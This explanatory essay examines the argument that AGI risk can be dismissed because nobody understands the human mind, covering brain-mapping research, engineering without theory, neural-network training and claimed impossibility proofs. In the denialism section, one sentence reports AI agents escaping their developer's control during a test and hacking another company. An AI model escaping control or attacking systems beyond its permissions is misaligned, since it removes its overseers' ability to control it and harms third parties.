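# Can AGI risk be dismissed because human minds are not understood?

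## What is the argument, and who makes it?

People who make the argument from lack of understanding say that nobody knows how human cognition works, so engineers cannot reproduce it, and warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be set aside. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, however it works inside. AGI risk is the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Those who take this risk seriously usually reply that the danger does not depend on machines thinking or feeling as humans do. They worry about capable systems that their makers cannot interpret and that pursue goals nobody intended.

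A short 2024 post from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, makes a typical popular version of the argument. Its writer complains that people who expect AI to overtake the human brain forget that AI does not emulate the human mind, and asks how it could when nobody understands everything the brain does. The writer cites research suggesting that the cerebellum, which neuroscientists long linked mainly with movement, may have cognitive functions, as well as the recent discovery of a new type of brain cell. The writer concludes that nobody can recreate the entire brain with computer technology while so much about it is unknown. Motherboard, a technology news site, had briefly made the same argument ten years earlier, saying that people cannot model the brain because they do not know how it works at the level of specific processes.

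### The argument in steps

Popular versions leave steps out. Written in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody understands human cognition.
2. Engineers cannot build what they do not understand.
3. So engineers cannot build a human-like mind.
4. Only a human-like mind, with feelings or a will, would be dangerous.
5. So people can dismiss AGI risk.

Step 3 depends on both earlier steps. Step 1 is about a gap in neuroscience and psychology, and it has no bearing on engineering without step 2, the claim that such a gap stops a builder. Step 2 rules out nothing in particular without step 1, which is the example of something engineers do not understand. If both are true, step 3 follows, but only for as long as step 1 stays true, so ignorance in 2026 does not guarantee that step 3 will hold in 2060.

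Step 3 gives a reader reason to accept step 5 only if the reader also accepts step 4. Even if engineers cannot build a human-like mind, they might build something quite different that plans, writes software and runs experiments. Step 3 leaves open whether such a machine would be dangerous, and step 4 is the claim that it would be harmless.

The ISACA writer is in this position. The writer argues that AI copies only a small part of what the brain does. The writer then worries that the copy leaves out the brain's "guardrails", that nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour by comparing it with a human mind, and that developers may be creating "a population of psychopathic monsters". The post's main cause for alarm is therefore a machine's unlikeness to people, which step 4 treats as a comfort.

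The word "human-like" is also ambiguous. Ignorance about the brain supports, at most, the claim that engineers cannot build a machine that works like a brain. But readers can easily take "human-like" to mean performing as well as a person, which turns the claim into a much stronger one about AGI itself. Ignorance about the brain supports that stronger claim only if a machine must work like a brain to perform like one. If the stronger claim were true, the argument would not need step 4, because there is no AGI risk without AGI.

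The best-known defenders each argue for part of the chain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defends step 4 in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He writes that an AI would need both intent and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards people, and he thinks such a machine is centuries away. The philosopher John Searle also defends step 4, arguing that a machine's malicious motivation cannot be real without consciousness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprints the passage, from his review of a book on AGI risk, in its critical reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith defend the stronger form of step 3, that AGI is impossible, because they hold that no mathematical model able to run on a computer can capture a system as complex as the brain. The cognitive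 scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues also defend a strong form of step 3. They offer a proof meant to show that producing human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computing time would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

These last two cases differ from the ISACA post, whose writer argues from what people do not know about the brain. Landgrebe and Smith claim to know that the brain belongs to a class of systems that computers cannot model, and they kept this core claim in a revised 2025 edition. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim a positive result, about learning. Such claims could be true even if step 2 were false, so refuting the popular version of the argument does not refute them.

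### The terms

Developers of current AI systems don't choose every part of them, as the word "building" in step 2 suggests. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. For instance, a network that sorts photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number and combines these numbers through successive layers of arithmetic, where the weights determine how much each number counts. It then produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and the same program gives different scores if the weights are changed.

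Training automatically adjusts a network's weights until the network scores well on a chosen measure. The training program gives the network examples, measures how far its answers fall short, calculates which way to adjust each weight to improve the score, makes the changes and repeats the process with more examples. The developers choose the measure, the examples and the layout of the network, but not the individual weights, which number in the billions in a large network.

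One result is that a system can be opaque, meaning that its makers cannot tell from its internal workings why it does what it does. This doesn't require secrecy. The owner of the photograph network can look up any weight in it and still have no idea which weights make it mistake a fox for a dog.

In this debate, an objective is the outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. Winning is a chess program's objective in this sense, because its moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Brooks means more than this when he writes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, does not help to give a machine "intent" or "wants". He might be right about wants as people have them, and a trained network could still have an objective in the sense defined here.

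Consciousness, or sentience, means having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. A thermostat presumably has none. The ISACA writer relies on this idea in saying that AI systems may appear to show emotions but do not feel them. As the terms are defined here, a system can have an objective without being conscious. The chess program has an objective and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences. This does not prove that a machine without experiences could be dangerous, but it does mean that definitions alone cannot settle step 4.

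### Skepticism and denial

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts some three dozen objections to worrying about AI into six groups. The argument from lack of understanding has no entry of its own, but its parts appear as separate objections: "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI", which is grouped with the objections about priorities, and "AI Can't be Conscious", which is grouped with the technical ones. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answers the first by conceding that current methods may not scale up to AGI and saying that safety researchers will need all the time they can get. He concedes nothing to the second, because in his view AI risk does not presuppose that a machine has experiences.

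Yampolskiy regards malicious design as the strongest point against skeptics of every kind. Even if engineers can avoid every accidental route to disaster, he argues, somebody could still make a dangerous AI on purpose. This argument has force against step 4 because the malice can come from the human designer rather than the machine. In the passage that MIRI reprints, Searle himself says it is easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human in sight, and he denies only that computers would set out to do so on their own. The argument does little against the strong form of step 3, because if nobody can build AGI, malicious engineers can't either and would be limited to less capable machines.

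*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, separates denial from skepticism. Deniers dismiss the idea that AI poses dangers, while skeptics accept that it could do harm but doubt how much and want more research. The 2021 paper instead limited outright denial to rejecting concern even about systems already in use. Yampolskiy granted there that "skepticism" was a reasonable name for doubts about future superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), since the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. In 2014 Brooks called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". That is denial of a particular danger under the 2023 definition but skepticism under the 2021 one, because he was talking about machines he expected to be centuries off. The two definitions will also give different labels to most people who assert step 5.

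Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy find the same error in a family of objections, which they group under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". The objector notes that people do not fully understand intelligence, or some ability of humans or machines, and concludes that nobody needs to worry. This skips from step 1 of the numbered argument to step 5. Their criticism of that leap is correct. Someone who doesn't understand minds has reason to be unsure what unfamiliar minds, or machines that do the work of minds, will be like, and is therefore badly placed to promise that they will be harmless.

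The diagnosis is less fair to someone who states steps 2 and 4 openly and argues for them. Their conclusion then depends on a claim about engineering and a claim about danger, either of which might be true. A critic can no longer answer the argument by pointing out the gap between steps 1 and 5, and has to show that one of those claims is false.

Some versions of the argument reach a milder conclusion. In a 2015 interview quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI with "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He didn't object to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities, only to proposing specific mechanisms against something so poorly understood. A person can hold that view and still take AGI risk seriously. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have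 already published a good deal, but this is little evidence that their methods will fit the eventual machines. Their better reply is that AI systems, unlike the cars in Littman's comparison, are already in use, so engineers can develop safeguards alongside them.

"Denial" is the critics' word, and many of the people they apply it to reject it. Yampolskiy, who modelled his definition on the language of climate change denial, defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He cites the AI safety community and open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence of a consensus. But people tend to join the AI safety community because they already think the risk is real, and he also quotes a 2009 panel of AI researchers who were skeptical overall about machines escaping human control on a large scale. His comparison with climate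 science implied more agreement than his paper documents, at least for 2021. He also attributes skeptics' views to conflicts of interest, cognitive biases and unfamiliarity with the literature, which may well be true of some skeptics but does not show that their views are wrong.

A dispute over the word "denial" began in late 2025, when Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, published "The rise of AI denialism" on the website Big Think. In a companion piece for VentureBeat, "AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk", he argued that denial had led the public to believe that AI is faltering and its output is "slop". He called this denial the first stage of grief at the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy".

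Two replies appeared in January 2026, from writers who agree on little else. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens accused Rosenberg of sliding from denialism, the rejection of established facts against strong evidence, to denial, an ordinary reaction to uncomfortable news. Stevens added that Rosenberg had not named a single denialist, and called the tactic poisoning the well. Stevens writes for a centre committed to human exceptionalism, so he is not neutral, but his complaint is still valid. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) objected that the label portrays opponents of AI as frightened, under-informed or given to wishful thinking, when they actually reject the premises of the people who promote it. Bender, a computational linguist, wants attention on the harm that companies do in making and selling today's systems. The 2021 definition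 of outright denial would not cover her, because it requires ignoring harm from existing systems.

Rosenberg was complaining about people who doubt that AI is improving and will spread through daily life, not about people who doubt that it could cause a catastrophe. Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* makes much the same charge of denial against journalism that portrays AI as incompetent or plays down its economic effects. By September 2026 writers were also applying the charge to people who dismiss the danger of AI. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* appeared after OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the same season Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that news coverage ignores critical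 voices or relegates them to a "sceptics box", and argued that the real disagreement is more about how the industry frames the debate than about anyone's probability estimates.

Very little of this dispute is about the human mind. A critic who thinks chatbots are useless and a critic who thinks AGI can't be built until we have a theory of the brain may get the same label without sharing any premises. Only the second critic is arguing from our lack of understanding of the mind.

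## Must engineers understand a mind before they can build one?

The first step of the argument, that nobody understands human cognition, is largely true. Neuroscientists can explain how a nerve cell fires, and they know roughly which parts of the cortex deal with sight and which with movement. But nobody can yet explain how some 86 billion neurons together produce a sentence or a plan, or even how a worm's neurons produce its behavior, in enough detail for an engineer to build from the explanation.

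### How far brain science has got

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, after a fifteen-year project tracing nerve fibres by hand through printed microscope images. That map has not been enough for modellers to reproduce the worm's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes how much is still missing.

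One difficulty is that neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map. In one experiment the review describes, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. The worm's genes code for more than 300 small signalling molecules of this kind, called neuropeptides, and no computer model of the worm includes them. The best recordings of the worm's nervous system at work cover only about half of its neurons at once.

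BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime", not a digital copy of the nervous system. A living worm also sleeps and learns which smells go with food.

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 of them, with 54.5 million connections between them, in the brain of one adult female. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a running model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts on the map by a single constant, which they found by trial and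 error. The model was crude, but it correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming, so a wiring diagram is clearly useful.

By September 2026 there was a larger map. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that it covers over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and that within days of its release programmers had used it to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber program had learned one track and could not play others. In some other projects, programmers had trained flexible software on top of the map, which made the fly's wiring irrelevant. Mineault adds that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but not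 their exact strength, their delay or the cells' electrical properties.

The startup Eon Systems claims to have gone further, with a complete emulation of a fly's brain that controls a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model is based on Shiu's published work, and the company had not released its new work linking the brain to the body. Eon also says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years, which would be a large jump from the current state of research on mice.

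The largest achievement there so far covers a piece of brain the size of a grain of sand. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing it. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and spent about six months imaging them. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, though people have checked only a subset of the neurons for errors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest comparable human sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and that researchers have fully checked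 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The ISACA writer is right that nobody can recreate the whole brain today. Crick's example is a warning against saying "never", but the review gives no reason to expect a human brain on a computer soon. Its writers expect whole-brain recording of single neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

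What this ignorance prevents depends on what engineers are trying to build. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, from an emulation, which does this by carrying out the same internal process, down to some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

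Emulating a brain requires knowing which of its details to copy, just as someone copying a page in a language they cannot read must still tell the letters from the stains. Brain researchers do not yet know which details these are. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins and the chemicals that alter how neurons respond among those that may or may not matter. This lack of understanding is a real obstacle to copying a brain, but an AGI need not be a copy.

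### Turing's short program

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an early reason to expect slow progress in working out how a mind works from its behavior. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and he suggested that even a thousand years would not be long enough.

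Turing was answering the claim that people cannot be machines because no set of laws governs what they do. His program followed laws that an observer would not have found, so failing to find the laws of human behaviour is no evidence that there are none. But the example also supports the first step of the argument. If an observer cannot work out so small a program from its behaviour, nobody should expect to work out the human mind just by watching what people say and do. Neuroscientists are better placed than Turing's observer because they can examine the brain directly, but the state of worm research suggests that the job is still hard.

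The example does not support the second step, that engineers cannot build what they do not understand. The challenge was to predict one particular program exactly, and a machine can be good at a task without matching any particular mind. Turing made this point himself with the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuously varying quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact value for pi, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities.

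### Making before theory

People have built many things before they had a theory of how those things worked, so the second step is not a general rule.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first theoretical analysis of what limits such engines, though he still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. Physicists did not state the laws of thermodynamics in their modern form until about 1850, when steam was already driving mills, ships and trains.

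The engine builders did know, however, that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses and that air pressure will then push a piston into the cylinder. They could also measure how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. In the 1760s James Watt, who was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, noticed that it wasted most of its steam in reheating a cylinder that each stroke had cooled. He arranged for the steam to condense in a separate vessel, which saved a great deal of fuel. To make this improvement, he had to understand where the engine was losing heat, but not what heat was.

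Animal breeders knew even less about the mechanism they relied on. Robert Bakewell was producing sheep that fattened unusually fast in the eighteenth century, but Gregor Mendel didn't publish his laws of inheritance until 1866, and biologists paid them little attention until 1900. Even Darwin, who learned a great deal from breeders, proposed an incorrect theory of inheritance. Bakewell knew that offspring resemble their parents and that mating close relatives tends to fix a trait. He also hired out his rams, which let him compare their offspring on many farms. He could recognise a better sheep without knowing how its body came to be better.

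Aspirin shows that people can know exactly what a thing consists of, and how to make it reliably, without knowing why it works. Chemists at the German company Bayer made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, and the company was selling it two years later. The chemists knew which molecule they had made and how to make more, and doctors could see that it lowered fevers and relieved pain. Nobody knew how it did this until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

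These cases show that the second step is false if it means that makers need a theory of how the finished product works. It is much more plausible if it means only that they need to understand something. Newcomen, Bakewell and Bayer's chemists all started with something that worked a little or a procedure they could vary, and they could tell a better result from a worse one. But the argument's first step is only that people lack a theory of human cognition. AI developers still have a procedure they can vary and a way to score the results.

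A defender of the argument can fairly object that these examples are all successes. Alchemists also worked for centuries without a good theory. They could recognise gold when they saw it, but no amount of trial and error at a furnace could have turned lead into gold, because heating and mixing do not change the nucleus of an atom. To the people doing it, a search that cannot succeed can feel much like one that will succeed next year. The history of engineering therefore shows that people can sometimes build things without a theory, but not that they can build a mind that way. A mind is also far more complex than an engine or a drug.

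### Evolution

Natural selection produced minds without understanding them. Animals vary, they pass on some of their differences, and some leave more descendants than others. Brains appeared around half a billion years ago, as Dorkenwald and colleagues note, and one line of descent eventually led to humans, who can do algebra. People who believe that minds have a designer will reject this example. For everyone else, it is the best single reason to doubt that only someone who understands minds can produce one.

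The usual objection is that evolution had vast amounts of time and an astronomical number of trials, because every animal that ever lived counts as one. Each trial also took place in a complete physical world that nobody had to build. No laboratory could repeat this. If engineers had to search as blindly as evolution did, its example would not help them.

Turing had already considered how to speed up a search of this kind. He estimated that a program able to converse well might need a billion binary digits, and that about sixty people would need fifty years to write it by hand. He proposed instead to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. The experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.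 He called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and hoped an intelligent experimenter could work faster, since someone who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to remove it.

Turing presented this as a hope, admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He did not consider his own experiment with a child machine really successful. But he expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he observed that this made it seem strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

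A less familiar objection is that evolution may have been lucky. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants would still look back on a process that had succeeded, because the other planets would have nobody to look back. So human existence proves that a process without understanding can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely such a process is to do so. People who argue that AGI will be easy because evolution produced intelligence overlook this. Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that understanding is not a precondition.

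### Training with one weight

Modern training is faster than natural selection because it calculates which way to change each weight instead of relying on chance to produce a useful change.

For example, a network might have a single weight, *w*, and multiply its input by *w*. If the input is 2, the prediction is 2*w*. The developer wants the network to predict 6. The training program measures the error with a loss, a number that shrinks as the prediction improves. Here the loss is (2*w* − 6)². The weight starts at 1, so the prediction is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.

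The program now works out the slope of the loss, which is how steeply the loss would rise if *w* went up a little. Calculus gives the slope as 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 when *w* is 1. A negative slope means the loss will fall if *w* rises. The program multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, and the program repeats the process from there.

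| Updates so far | Weight *w* | Prediction 2*w* | Loss (2*w* − 6)² | Slope 4(2*w* − 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |

Each update removes four fifths of the remaining distance, so the weight approaches 3. Anybody could easily have solved 2*w* = 6 and typed in the 3, but nobody did, and the procedure never uses the solution. It needs only a way to score an answer and a way to find the slope.

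The developer did type in the 6, the rule that the network multiplies, the formula for the loss and the step size. A bad choice can ruin the process. With a step size of 0.25, the weight jumps from 1 to 5, then back to 1, and repeats this forever. With any larger step, every update makes the error worse.

A language model learns in the same way on a much larger scale. The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that point is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The program finds the slope for each of the network's billions of weights,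 adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this on more text, often trillions of tokens in total. Developers usually follow this with further training, such as on people's ratings of the model's answers or on problems whose answers a program can check.

Nobody gives the network a theory of grammar or a description of how people think. It lowers its loss by learning whatever regularities in the text help with prediction. Some are simple, such as "of" often following "capital", while others require something more like a method.

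### A method that nobody wrote

One small network is an unusually clear example of training arriving at a method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock face. Their main example used the numbers 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 at 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network received examples with their answers, but no rule for addition and no definition of a remainder.

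The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the pairs it had not seen, which means it had memorised the examples. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

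Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights to find out what the network was doing. It was turning numbers into angles. To add *a* and *b*, it represents each number as a rotation around a circle, using sines and cosines, and combines them with identities that many people meet at school, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

This gives the network the angle for *a* + *b*. A full turn brings a rotation back to its starting point, so the sum and its remainder have the same angle. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of an angle proportional to *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

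The network adds up the scores from five rotations, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns per loop. A single rotation making one turn per loop would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbour about 0.998, which are too close to tell apart in practice. If all five rotations count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

The researchers had good evidence that they had identified the method correctly. When they removed the five key frequencies from the network's calculations, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. They also found that the trigonometric method had been forming over a long period before the apparently sudden jump, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

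So people trained a network that did something correctly, and only later learned how it did it. This is a direct counterexample to the second step, but a modest one, because the mathematics was centuries old, any programmer can write modular addition in one line, and the researchers knew the right answer to every question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of analysis most completely, but large models are much harder to analyze.

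Later work found that the method can vary. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks learn modular addition by one of two methods, which researchers named "Clock" and "Pizza". "Clock" resembles the way people read a clock. The trainers left the choice of method to the training program, and "Pizza" was new to them, though researchers could still make sense of it.

### Grown, not crafted

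In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on AGI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to the chapter, accepts that AI systems are code running on computers but says they are "unlike traditional handcrafted software". On this view, engineers understand the training process but not the system it produces.

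If this is right, the second step of the argument fails for the way developers build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers might well make a mind they do not understand, and they count that lack of understanding as part of the danger.

The slogan leaves out the knowledge that developers can put into their choices of layout, data and measure. Many networks that recognise images apply the same small set of weights to every part of the picture, which builds in the fact that a cat in the corner is still a cat. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early network of this kind in 1980, took the idea from research on the visual cortex of cats, so partial knowledge of brains has helped AI. The designers of the modular-addition network did not write its trigonometric method, but their settings determined whether the network would find it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network never moved from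 memorising to a general method without regularisation, a training technique that, in their set-up, favours smaller weights.

"Grown" can also wrongly suggest that an AI system develops by itself. A company chooses to train it and pays a great deal to do so. Breeding is a better comparison. Bakewell did not design his sheep's muscles, but he chose which rams to use, so it would have been odd for him to disclaim responsibility for the flock.

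These objections weaken the slogan more than they support the second step. Developers need skill to choose a layout or a step size, and they rely on partial theories and a lot of trial and error. None of this amounts to a theory of human cognition, so a gap in that theory does not stop them.

A deeper objection is that training improves a network's score on a measure, and a falling loss does not show that the process will end in general intelligence. The one-weight network illustrates this too. Suppose the developer wants it to square its input, turning 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. The network cannot do this because it can only multiply every input by the same number. Training will settle on a weight of about 2.69, which gives roughly 5.4 and 8.1, and more training will not help. The loss falls steadily towards a minimum above zero. Someone who watched only the early improvement might have expected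 it to continue.

The makers of today's networks could be in the same position as that developer, or as the alchemists, without knowing it. Their networks are far more flexible, and predicting text rewards a much wider range of abilities than squaring two numbers does. But even if a network can represent a solution, training may not find the right weights in a reasonable time, and the data may not contain what the network would need to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that such a limit applies to human-level cognition.

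## Has anyone proved that human-level AI is impossible?

Nobody has proved this, although two groups have made serious attempts. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI would need a mathematical model of the brain and that no such model is possible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no machine could learn to behave like a human from examples in a realistic amount of time.

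Before Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no share in a culture. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig replied in their AI textbook that a more accurate title would be "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do", since researchers had moved on from hand-written rules to networks that learn. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Fjelland recounts this exchange and thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown that Dreyfus was basically right.

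### What a proof would have to do

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in a strict sense, in which mathematics guarantees that nobody will ever find a solution. Their example is the halting problem. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

The proof starts by assuming that a checker could correctly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input, and does the opposite. The contrary program runs forever if the checker predicts stopping, and stops if the checker predicts running forever. When the contrary program receives its own text, the checker's prediction about it must therefore be wrong,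 so no such checker can exist.

This reasoning does not depend on how the checker works, so it also applies to any checker people might write in a thousand years. But it only rules out a checker that is right about every program, and programmers can often show that a particular program will stop. A proof that AGI is impossible would likewise need to cover future methods, and it would need to be about AGI itself, not just about a wider class of problems that includes AGI.

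### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith define a system as a collection of elements whose interactions over time produce some behaviour. In a logic system, such as a traditional chess program, the elements follow strict rules, and a mathematical model can predict the behaviour almost exactly. A complex system is one that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology.

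Landgrebe and Smith describe two features that make complex systems unpredictable. Such systems are non-ergodic, which means that averaging over space and time loses information, and non-Markovian, which means that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation has both features. Their example is how long to pause before speaking. The right pause is different at a memorial dinner, at a cocktail party and in an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it also depends on the other person's mood and social standing, or on whether they have just looked at their phone. An average pause would often be wrong, and so would one based only on the last sentence.

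They regard turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, as one of the simplest complex systems. They say that even a primitive single-celled organism involves more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules, and that nobody can model it as a whole. The human brain is far more complex than either.

They then argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and they claim that no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and compare the hope of building it with the hope of building a perpetual motion machine.

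Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines this argument premise by premise. He is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He observes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can predict. This makes it true by definition that nobody can predict complex systems, but it leaves open whether the brain is complex in that sense. Counting the brain's parts doesn't settle the question, because the air in a balloon has far more molecules than the brain has neurons, yet a balloonist can manage very well with its temperature and pressure. Rapaport also quotes the textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems, which rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as "algorithmic".

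His main complaint is that "cannot" has two meanings in the book. It might mean that people know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that there can be no such method. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence mostly supports the first. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say that a suitable one would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leaders in the field who have ruled this out.

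Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, although their descendants invented it. He is right that Landgrebe and Smith promise an impossibility like that of the halting problem but don't give that kind of proof. A long record of failed methods is still some evidence that a task is hard, but the comparison with perpetual motion overstates that evidence. A perpetual motion machine would break well-tested laws of physics, whereas no one has identified a law that AGI would break, and billions of generally intelligent brains already exist.

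Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical reason when they write that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". If a model starts with an error of one part in a million and the error doubles at every step, it will be as large as the quantity itself after about twenty steps. Weather forecasters face a similar problem, and better measurements extend their useful forecasts by only a few days. Rapaport takes the remark to be about how long the computation would take, which looks like a misreading, since a fast computation can deviate from reality just as a slow one can.

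A better answer to the point about drift is that drift only prevents us from predicting what one particular system will do. A weather model that no longer matches the actual weather after three weeks can still produce realistic wind and rain. Similarly, a machine could fail to predict a person's next remark and still reply sensibly to it, as people do when they talk to one another.

As Rapaport points out, Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that people cannot fully analyse include steam engines and computers, which engineers have built anyway.

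### Does AGI need an emulation of the brain?

If nobody can model the brain well enough to emulate it, that rules out AGI only if AGI requires an emulation. Rapaport finds no good support for the premise that it requires one. He applies the distinction between simulation and emulation to programs of any kind. For example, two programs that both alphabetize lists of names simulate each other, but one emulates the other only if it also works the same way, perhaps by comparing the same names in the same order.

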